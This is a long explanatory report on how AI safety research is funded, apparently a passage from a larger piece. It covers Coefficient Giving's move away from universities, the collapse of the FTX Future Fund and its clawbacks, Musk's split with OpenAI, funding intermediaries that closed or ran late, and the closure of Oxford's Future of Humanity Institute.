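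Coefficient's plans give several reasons for the shift. It wants grantees to spend more on computing and to pay salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Universities usually have pay scales and can't easily offer one researcher several times a professor's salary. Coefficient also hopes that people at AI companies will leave to start new organisations. Project Tailwind, its call for founders, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A university department could hardly hire enough people to use a grant at the top of that range in a few years.

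Speed matters too. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up to interest other mathematicians in AI safety. The institute may still join a university. Under Harvard's overhead rules, however, a professor could need more than 12 days just to get a waiver for a grant from Coefficient. A funder that believes very powerful AI may arrive within a few years has reason to avoid such delays, even if it values academic research.

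None of this shows that universities are getting less money. In May and June 2025, Berkeley alone received nearly $6.5 million for its cyberattack benchmark, a study of how advanced models behave, and Steinhardt's computing. Good Ventures lists another $484,000 in May for Michigan State University to study how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If universities received $94 million from Coefficient in 2025, a similar amount in 2026 would be only 9% of Coefficient's budget. Their share could fall by more than half even if the amount stayed the same, but they would still have more trouble keeping researchers when non-profits offered better pay.

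### Companies and campus donors

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing to Britain over five years. CNA reports that the computers are for testing the safety of AI agents and helping researchers to strengthen safeguards. The pledge will support work at Oxford, Imperial College London and University College London, but neither Nvidia nor the universities appear to have published each university's share.

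Nvidia's pledge of computing has a stated value of $50 million a year, five times what Schmidt gave for AI safety in 2025. If all of it went to universities, it would cover the computing of about 58 laboratories on the scale of Steinhardt's. The pledge probably costs Nvidia less than its stated value, because Nvidia makes the chips. Laboratories would still need grants from other funders to pay the students and postdocs who use the computing.

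It is also unclear how much of the computing will be used for research on serious harm. The Oxford-led project, BOLD, develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and operate alongside people, which could make them more useful as well as safer. Imperial's part is robotics safety, but preventing a robot from hitting a factory worker has little to do with existential risk.

Other companies offer cash, but much less. Mercor, which sells data for training AI, has committed $5 million to safety research at universities and other institutions in America and Britain. The AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund, set up in 2023 with just over $10 million, appears to be winding down.

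Universities have much more success raising money for AI in general than for AI safety. Observer describes nine recent gifts to American campuses that total about $1.43 billion, more than twice Manifund's total for AI safety in 2025. More than half is Michael and Susan Dell's $750 million for the University of Texas at Austin, mostly for a medical campus with a hospital designed around AI. Others pay for cancer research, new colleges of computing or professors across many subjects. Some include research on trustworthy AI or ethics, but only one of the nine, $30 million for Binghamton University in New York State (2% of the total), is mainly for making AI safe and reliable.

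Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg and a Binghamton graduate, led the group of donors behind that gift in January 2026. It established the Center for AI Responsibility and Research to study the safety, security and transparency of AI systems. The state university system is adding $25 million for a building and equipment. Secunda was not one of the donors who built the field. He gave to a university he already knew, which is consistent with Shekhtman and colleagues' findings.

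EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, a release from the state governor, describes the centre as the first independent AI research centre at an American public university. This is doubtful, because Berkeley, also a public university, opened CHAI almost ten years earlier. The release emphasises trustworthy AI for public services and does not mention existential risk, so the centre may do little of the research that Tallinn or Coefficient would fund.

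The donors have not said whether the $30 million is an endowment. If Binghamton invested all of it and spent 4% annually, the centre would have $1.2 million a year indefinitely, slightly more than CHAI's founding grant provided each year. If Binghamton instead spent the money over ten years, the centre would have $3 million a year and then need another donor.

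## What happens to researchers when a donor fails or withdraws?

A university group can lose its funding when a donor goes bankrupt, quarrels with the recipients or becomes more interested in something else. It can also lose funding when an intermediary closes or decides late, even if the donor is still willing to give. FHI closed in 2024 because of problems with its host university, not its donors.

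The reason a donor stops funding affects how much warning researchers get. A donor who has only lost interest can pay an exit grant, a final grant meant to give the recipient time to find other money. A bankrupt donor can't, and its creditors may demand earlier grants back.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of its money. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its staff resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

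The fund made decisions much faster than most funders. Its three-week open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69. It also gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI.

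Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, calculated that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million of the announced grants. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of over $100,000 each. Some of the money was for subjects other than AI safety, such as pandemics and economic growth. The table lists seven announced grants for academic AI safety research, totaling $4.04 million.

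| Researcher | University | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine | Cornell | $1,500,000 | Mathematical theory of AI alignment |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | $800,000 | How AI systems can learn people's underlying values |
| Sergey Levine | Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade |
| Olle Häggström | Chalmers | $380,000 | Existential risk and risks from AI |
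| Gabriel Recchia | Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown | Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match a person's |
| Claudia Shi | Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student in AI safety |

The Cornell grant was as large as the biggest award in FLI's 2015 competition, an award that FHI and CSER shared. The Future Fund had also recommended $160,000 for a visiting researcher at CSER to write a book on African thought about the long-term future, and $100,000 for BERI to hire a second person for its core operations. If BERI lost that money, the university groups it served would have had less help, including groups that had never applied to the fund.

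Nobody seems to have published a list of the grants the fund paid in full before November. Early reports covered possible losses rather than actual ones. Slashdot's *Will FTX's Collapse Strand Scientists?* quotes *Science* magazine as reporting that much of the work Bankman-Fried had backed was at risk. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) lists philosophical research on AI and humanity's long-term prospects among the projects in danger.

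Howcroft found one student who lost everything he had been promised. Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. His fees and living costs were about £45,000 a year, so the grant would have covered nearly three years. It had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, less than 12 weeks after the bankruptcy. He couldn't find any, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

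Kettnaker had one funder and no reserves. A professor on the list who lost a grant would normally have kept a university salary, and might have found other money for a student. The fund made decisions in 72 hours, but that was little help to someone whose payment took months. He might have been safer if Cambridge had refused to let him start until the money was in the university's account, although he would then have lost a year.

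### Demands for the money back

Recipients whom the fund had already paid faced a possible clawback, a legal demand that they return the money. The people managing a bankrupt company try to recover as much as they can for its creditors, who in this case included FTX's customers. On 5 February 2023, FTX's bankruptcy managers asked recipients of FTX money to return it by the end of the month and threatened to sue those who refused. The announcement did not name the Future Fund.

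Howcroft reported that payments made within 90 days of the bankruptcy could be subject to clawback, which would cover those made from 13 August 2022 onward. American bankruptcy law also allows claims on earlier transfers, up to two years old, if the payer intended to defraud its creditors, or was insolvent and got too little in return. Gifts are an obvious target for such claims, and the Future Fund made all its grants within those two years.

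FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to file its claims. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of grants between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many planned to wait and see. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. Waiting was reasonable, but it left researchers with money they might have to repay after spending it. A group with $1 million in its account that might have to repay $500,000 could safely plan to spend only the other $500,000.

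Another recipient, a student in the United States, was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000 without waiting for a demand. The student guessed from the size of online groups that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each, but that number could be far too high. Some people who had received less than $50,000 later got clawback letters. However, FTX's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered.

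By 2024 FTX had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. A large part of this probably came from Effective Ventures Foundation USA. In November 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court to approve a settlement of about $22.5 million with the charity (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). Effective Ventures was the legal home of several effective altruism projects. According to a statement in an EA Forum discussion started by habryka, Effective Ventures had already secured the money for its settlements, and its projects would not have to contribute more. A small research group would have found it much harder to repay a grant it had already spent on salaries.

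In the clearest university case, which did not involve AI safety, Stanford agreed to return more than $5.5 million it had received from FTX's foundation and related companies, largely for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Stanford could easily afford this. No university AI safety group appears to have announced a repayment, but some may have settled privately.

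### Who replaced the money?

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered its fast grants to applicants who couldn't wait for a normal round. Neither had promised to replace every grant. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks for a time, because with such a large funder gone, more good projects would be competing for its money.

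FTX's collapse made researchers more dependent on the donors who remained. Suppose a laboratory got half its money from the Future Fund and half from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy replaced all the lost money, the laboratory's budget would stay the same, but it would have one funder instead of two.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory, almost exactly the amount the Future Fund had announced for her. No published source connects the two grants, and she was an established Berkeley professor who had already worked with Open Philanthropy at CHAI. Kettnaker was a first-term doctoral student and had no such history with another funder.

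### Musk's quarrel with OpenAI

OpenAI was never part of a university, but its split with Musk is the best-documented one between a major AI safety donor and a laboratory. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders announced that backers had committed $1 billion. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk had urged them to announce that figure and offered to provide whatever the others did not.

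According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Musk gave its non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. The total, about $135 million, was 14% of what the founders had announced. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given about $100 million, but in his lawsuit against OpenAI the following year he put the figure at just over $44 million. The figure for his contribution is fairly reliable because the two sides almost agree on it.

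Musk and OpenAI disagree about why he stopped giving. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need far more money for computing than donors were likely to give, and discussed setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk wanted most of the shares, control of the board and to be chief executive, and that he withheld money during the negotiations. He left the board in February 2018. The public explanation at the time was a possible conflict with Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI.

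In a September 2017 email in the court record, Musk told the others he would stop giving money unless they firmly committed to remaining a non-profit, because otherwise he would be paying for their start-up. The email supports his claim that he objected to the commercial plan, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's claim that he would have accepted a company under his own control. Each side chose emails that helped its case. The lawsuit also counts contributions up to September 2020, which indicates that his support didn't end all at once.

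OpenAI survived the immediate shortage because Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. A university group that loses its main donor might also find someone to cover its costs, but it can't sell shares. It can look for other grants, get help from the university, or shrink.

### Donors who changed their priorities

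In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several smaller areas, including research on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally, and work on the welfare of wild animals and some invertebrates. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that supporting so many causes also took up his time and attention and hurt his reputation; the decision was not due to a lack of money.

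The decision did not cover AI safety, and no university AI safety group appears to have reported losing a grant because of it. It mattered more to philosophers who study the possible minds of AI systems, because they had to look for support elsewhere. Their options included a private fund that, according to Manifund, Longview has run for that subject. Longview's website no longer has a page for the fund.

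The 2024 decision also shows a limitation of the statistic that more than 99% of Coefficient Giving's recommended grants go through. Once Moskovitz and Tuna have ruled out an area, the staff have little reason to recommend grants in it, so the rejection doesn't appear in that figure. A professor on excellent terms with the programme staff can still lose funding because the donors have reconsidered the whole subject. Other laboratories working on it would lose theirs at the same time and compete for the same replacement money.

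A donor can also change plans before any money arrives. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived and that the plan has disappeared from the foundation's website. This probably did little harm to researchers who hadn't planned around the money, but an institute that had budgeted for a share of it would have been in trouble.

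FLI paused its doctoral fellowship in the autumn of 2026, when students usually apply for doctorates that start the following year, so those hoping to begin in 2027 have lost a possible source of funding. The pause applies to new applications, and there is no sign that FLI has withdrawn support from current fellows. A student who has already started is therefore much better off than Kettnaker was.

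FLI has not explained what it is reconsidering. Its only open funding programme on 1 November was for people who make videos and other media about AI safety. Its 2025 grants included $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company. FLI may be moving its money from research to persuading the public, which would be consistent with its campaigning on AI policy. But it could also bring the fellowships back in 2027 with different terms, so it's too early to call the pause a withdrawal.

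Even a temporary pause in funding can permanently affect that year's applicants. Someone who can't get funding for a doctorate in AI safety may study another subject or take a job, and may not apply again. A new assistant professor who needs students to establish a laboratory is also less able to wait a year for the next applicants than a well-funded supervisor.

### Intermediaries that closed or ran late

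The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and had made grants since 2017, mostly of $10,000 to $150,000, enough to support a doctoral student for a while or a researcher between posts. In August 2026 EA Funds, which ran the fund, announced that the fund was closing. The outgoing managers said this was partly because of friction within the organisation over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

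The fund had shrunk well before it closed. Up to 2024 it gave between $5 million and $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. For 2025 its public database lists 20 grants worth $1.2 million. The database may be incomplete, because EA Funds adds old grants months later, but late entries are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 75%. Applicants who lost their chance of a grant in 2025 got no announcement telling them to look elsewhere.

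The closure was orderly by comparison. The fund had about $3.7 million left and set aside around $2.8 million of it, mainly for existing applicants, and $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which plans to make grants of a similar size. EA Funds also sent current applications to the first round of Lightcone Commons, so applicants didn't have to start again. Lightcone Commons expected to make recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November it had published no results, although it had apparently notified at least one recipient. The Transformative AI Fund had not published any grants either.

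Coefficient Giving made a similar change with less of a gap. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to pay for it. BlueDot was already making grants, and it decides on these applications in 12 days on average. Recipients of the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund also had some protection. The Meridian Institute, which administered the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' forum took over and named more recipients that December. In both cases, an organisation with money and staff was ready to take over before the previous manager left.

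An intermediary can cause problems without closing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped accepting applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and didn't publish its recommendations until 30 September. Three weeks before publication, Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of the company that runs the process, admitted that it had "created confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions. The company had also declined to pass on some applications that the evaluators recommended. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

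The fund recommended more than double the top of its own estimate for the round, so these problems didn't reflect a shortage of money. A university group with enough reserves may gain more from a large grant in the autumn than from a small one in the spring, but a decision at the end of September is of little use to a postdoc whose contract ends in July.

On 3 October, after publishing its grant recommendations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received an early grant, but Tallinn and Moskovitz would not pay the rest. Wentworth doesn't work at a university, and this was one recommendation out of more than 100, so most recipients need not expect the same treatment. But a professor who offers someone a job as soon as a grant appears on the fund's website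 takes a greater risk than one who waits for the money to arrive. The fund also lowered the round's total by about $1.4 million within two weeks and warned that details could still change.

### How much harm does a gap in funding do?

We can't tell from the cases above how often researchers leave after losing a grant, because those who find other money rarely make the news. The best measurements come from American medical research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines people working on R01s, the standard research grants of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and then the laboratory has to apply for a renewal.

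The researchers looked at grants that the NIH renewed and called a laboratory "interrupted" if the new money came more than 30 days after the old grant ended. Comparison laboratories had a shorter gap or none. The researchers used university payroll records to identify who worked on each grant, including students, postdocs and technicians, and tax records to track their jobs and earnings.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because people in interrupted laboratories might have been more likely to leave anyway. Tham and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured how employment in the interrupted laboratories changed after the grant ended, then subtracted the change in the other laboratories over the same period. This removes constant differences between the two groups, but not the effect of something else that went wrong in the interrupted laboratories at the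 same time, such as poor results that both delayed the renewal and drove people away.

In laboratories with a single R01, an interruption in funding raised the probability that a person was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country permanently, and their chance of publishing in a given year fell by 90%. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than people whose grants continued without a gap. Earnings fell most for students, postdocs and other staff who were not professors.

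Most people in interrupted laboratories did not lose their careers. In a group the size of CHAI in 2022, with about 30 graduate students and postdocs, an effect of 3 percentage points would mean about one more person out of work or abroad. Losing that person could still be serious if no one else understood an important experiment. These laboratories eventually got their money, so the study measures the harm from a delayed grant, not a lost one. Researchers whose FTX grants never arrived were probably harmed more.

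Tham and colleagues found little or no such harm in laboratories with more than one R01. This is good evidence that a second grant protects staff, even when it comes from the same funder, since all R01s come from the NIH. A laboratory whose grants end at different times can move a postdoc to the grant that is still running. Two Coefficient grants with different end dates would protect an AI safety laboratory from a late renewal in the same way. They would protect it much less if Moskovitz and Tuna left the field, because neither grant would be renewed.

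The figures from medicine are hard to apply to AI because the job markets differ. Computer scientists can often get a well-paid job at a technology company, so an AI safety student who loses funding may earn more rather than 20% less. The university still loses a researcher, and the field may too, depending on the student's work at the company. Philosophers and policy researchers have fewer such jobs available. Independent non-profits were also hiring quickly in 2026, so some people who leave a university for lack of money will continue the same research elsewhere.

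Universities may also be less willing to cover a gap in private funding than a gap in NIH funding. A dean who expects the NIH to renew a grant can lend a laboratory money for two months with little risk. If a private donor has stopped answering emails, the dean doesn't know when the loan would be repaid. Relying on a single wealthy donor may therefore be riskier than the NIH results suggest, at least for researchers who can't easily move to a company.

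FTX's collapse could provide a more direct measurement. Whether the Future Fund paid a student in October 2022 or planned to pay in December probably had little to do with how good the student was. Someone with the payment dates could compare how many people in each group were still doing AI safety research in 2027. The group that was paid would have faced the threat of clawbacks, so the comparison would probably understate the harm of not being paid. There were at most a few dozen large university grants, but the smaller grants to students might make the sample large enough if there really were hundreds of them.

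## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close with money unspent?

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, although its main funder was still operating and had not publicly withdrawn its support. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totalling about $20.4 million, and FHI never spent a large part of the biggest one. FHI's difficulties were with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute.

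### Two large grants

In early 2017 FHI was receiving and spending about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly. The European Research Council, for example, awarded it €2 million to study how to make decisions when the risks are very uncertain.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 in general support. FHI planned to use £1 million to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. At its rate of spending, the reserves alone would have lasted 16 months instead of four. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains that FHI could then offer someone a job before learning the outcome of a grant application, or keep a researcher between grants. It also lists four reservations, including that junior researchers got little guidance and that much of FHI's most important work was Bostrom's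 own, but none concerns the Faculty. FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so Open Philanthropy may have kept any worries about Oxford private.

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended giving FHI up to £13,428,434 over three years. That was about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI spent in 2017. The grant was the largest donation in the Faculty's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The money was for research on AI, biosecurity and humanity's long-term prospects. It also paid for up to eight doctoral students and a new Research Scholars Programme, which gave people early in their careers two years at FHI.

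FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Sandberg remembers desks in every possible space and research meetings with standing room only.

### Why FHI couldn't spend the money

Oxford employed FHI's staff, and the Faculty handled their appointments and held FHI's account. Even when Bostrom had the money for a post and a good candidate, the candidate could not start work until the appointment had gone through the Faculty. Salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scales. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty, which was a serious problem for an institute that wanted computer scientists and biologists.

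The terms of the 2018 grant made hiring even more important. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start and earmarked the other £7.4 million or so for recruitment. If a post cost £75,000 a year, that would pay for 33 posts for three years, but FHI would have had to fill them all on the first day to spend the money in that time. If it had filled them at a steady pace over the three years, it would have spent only half.

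By January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of its 2018 grant, or roughly £9.5 million at the exchange rates of the time, according to the last update of its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*. The remaining £4 million or so was still conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg doesn't say how much was left unspent, or whether he includes money that Open Philanthropy had promised but never paid.

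He says the money went unspent because the Faculty had too little administrative capacity for so much hiring and then froze hiring altogether. Ough dates the freeze to late 2020, more than two years into a three-year grant. Unless Open Philanthropy extended the grant, the lack of administrative capacity probably mattered at least as much as the freeze.

### The freeze and the departures

The Faculty froze FHI's fundraising as well as its hiring, though it sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the Faculty meant to throttle FHI, but they inferred this from the restrictions. The Faculty doesn't seem to have published its reasons, and its chair declined to comment to Ough.

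Because FHI's staff were on short contracts, the Faculty could shrink it quickly by freezing hiring and renewals, without dismissing anyone. For example, if 40 people have three-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times, and the university renews none of them and hires nobody new, 27 people will be left after one year and 13 after two. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017, though some senior researchers, including Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, stayed until it closed.

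Donors still offered money during these years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, which according to Good Ventures went through the university. The fundraising freeze therefore had at least one large exception, unless FHI and the Faculty had agreed on this grant earlier. That November, Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,000 for FHI's administration through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK (Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives the date). Like BERI at Berkeley, a charity outside the university could pay for some administrative help, but it couldn't give a researcher an Oxford contract.

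FHI also lost at least one project because Oxford could not easily accept the money. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but part of the grant would have gone to software engineers outside the university. Arranging this proved too difficult, so the expansion didn't happen.

FHI's largest team left in 2021. Allan Dafoe had set it up in 2017 to study how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. According to Sandberg, the team left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in Washington and London in 2025. Interest in AI policy had grown enormously by then, so the team might have expanded at Oxford too if it had been free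 to hire.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its main funder, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

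In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email himself, with an apology repudiating it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. Staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but the university would not discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. In August a university representative told Bostrom that Oxford did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

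Senior staff looked for ways to save FHI. They considered hiring a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or moving to the physics faculty. Staff suspected that the philosophers had blocked the move to physics, but Ough offers no proof. Senior staff also considered leaving the university, but many were reluctant because they valued the association with Oxford.

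In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer.

### What each side says about the closure

FHI's closing statement, which 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes, gives the dates of the freeze, the decision on contracts and the closure, and Oxford doesn't seem to have disputed them. The reasons for these events are much less certain than the dates.

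Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after such a review. The spokesperson added that researchers elsewhere at Oxford were likely to continue the work. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* includes a similar statement, in which the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Oxford did not explain in either statement what was wrong with the existing structure.

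Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is only his account of a private conversation, but Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted it. It is also consistent with Sandberg's claim that the Faculty had too few administrators.

Sandberg and Bostrom mainly blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the Faculty, and Bostrom complained of pressure to conform. Both men lost their jobs at FHI and have reason to blame someone else. Their account of the rules' effects is still fairly convincing, because the freeze did happen and the governance team grew after it left. It is less convincing about why the Faculty imposed the freeze.

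Sandberg also admits that FHI was partly responsible. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his criticism of the Faculty, because people have little reason to invent their own failings. Ough gives examples of how FHI irritated the Faculty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

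None of these mistakes was serious, but they probably made the Faculty less willing to do favours for FHI. An institute that wants to hire quickly needs administrators who will handle unusual requests even when they are busy.

Some critics point instead to FHI's reputation. Cherwell quotes Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, calling the institute's work part of a "noxious ideology". Torres and others saw the 1996 email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. FHI also had links to effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried supported before his arrest for fraud.

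Neither the email nor the fraud could have caused the freeze, which began in 2020. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the email became public two months later. Both could still have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Having just cleared him, the university might have said this even if it were untrue. The email scandal did harm FHI by leaving it without a director for about seven months while its staff were trying to save it.

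FHI most likely closed because it created too much work for a small administration whose goodwill it had not earned. The scandals may then have discouraged anyone else at Oxford from taking it in. This is an inference from the order of events and former staff's accounts, since the people who made the decision have not explained it.

Oxford's actions elsewhere suggest that its objection was not to the institute's subject. The Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative has received Open Philanthropy money since then. In 2025 the initiative held a workshop on technical AI governance at a leading machine-learning conference and received 80 submissions. Ord now works on AI governance at the School.

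### Did the 2018 grant make things worse?

The grant gave the Faculty much extra work. According to Ough, FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Faculty had to process appointments in subjects its members didn't know, for an institute most of them had not chosen to build.

Open Philanthropy's money also gave FHI less reason to please the Faculty of Philosophy. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Ough thinks their values diverged further as FHI attracted funding that came with fewer obligations.

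It's unclear how much the Faculty gained in return. If Coefficient Giving's current 10% limit on overhead already applied in 2018, at most £1.2 million of the £13.4 million, or about £400,000 a year, would have been for overhead. Neither Oxford nor FHI seems to have published how much of that money went to the Faculty's own administrators. If they got little of it, the grant gave them more work without the means to do it.

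However, relations were poor before the grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator when CSER began in 2012, has written that being uncooperative constantly and seriously harmed FHI during his time there. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after the Faculty got a new chair in 2018. The grant arrived the same year, so it's hard to tell which mattered more.

Oxford's records could settle part of this question. If the average time to fill a post at FHI rose steadily with its budget from 2016, the size of the institute was probably the main problem. If it rose suddenly in 2018 or 2019, without a matching rise in requests to hire, that would suggest the Faculty's attitude had changed. Without such records, the best guess is that the grant made an existing problem worse.

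### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another Oxford institute with the same main funder, closed 15 months later. It studied how people can do the most good, mainly through philosophy, economics and psychology. Part of its work was on AI safety, including how to design an AI agent that would not resist being shut down. GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

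GPI was much more like an ordinary academic institute than FHI was. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and it trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Ough mentions GPI as a comparable institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and suggests that other academics found its work easier to recognise. If so, taking Open Philanthropy's money in that Faculty did not make FHI's troubles inevitable.

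GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its statement lists its achievements and says others will continue the research, but gives no reason for the closure. It doesn't mention a hiring freeze, a dispute with Oxford or a loss of funding.

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended £2,391,333 in general support for GPI over four years, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*. Those four years would have ended at about the time GPI closed, which may help explain the closure. But Open Philanthropy later recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through the Effective Ventures Foundation, and two further grants totalling £2,395,000 through the foundation and the university. GPI may have closed because its funding was ending, because its staff wanted to leave, or because Oxford no longer wanted to host it, but it has published nothing that favours one of these explanations.

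GPI is therefore weak evidence about either donors or the Faculty. It is useful for comparison mainly because it lasted seven years under the same Faculty, including more than four after FHI's freeze began. It closed even though, like FHI, it had an outside charity to pay for operations.

### Is long-term money better than a large grant?

FHI's last years support only part of Sandberg's conclusion that long-term, lightly restricted money is worth more than a large sum.

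Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's money unrestricted, and FHI did have wide freedom over what to study. But the 2018 grant lasted only three years, and FHI could get much of it only by hiring. Sandberg's preference for long-term money looks right on this point. If Open Philanthropy had spread the same £13.4 million over ten years, FHI would have had an extra £1.3 million a year. That would have more than doubled its 2017 budget, whereas the actual terms allowed the budget to grow to more than five times its size. With slower growth, the Faculty would have had far fewer appointments to process at once, and FHI would have had time to replace its informal management.

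A financial reserve would not necessarily have saved FHI. The £1 million that Open Philanthropy gave for reserves was meant for a gap between grants, when an institute has people it wants to keep but no money to pay them. By 2023 FHI had money but could not keep its people. Even a reserve large enough for ten years of salaries could not have kept a researcher at Oxford once the Faculty refused to renew the contract. A director working out how long FHI could continue would have needed to count the time left on contracts as well as the money in the bank.

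The 2017 general support did have one lasting result in Dafoe's governance programme, whose early work it partly funded before Open Philanthropy's much larger grant arrived. The programme outlived FHI because it left Oxford while it still had a team. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

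## Do donors decide what gets studied?

Sandberg remembers Open Philanthropy's money for FHI as unrestricted, and he doesn't accuse the funder of dictating results. But donors can change what a field studies without telling anyone what to do, in four ways that would each leave different evidence.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
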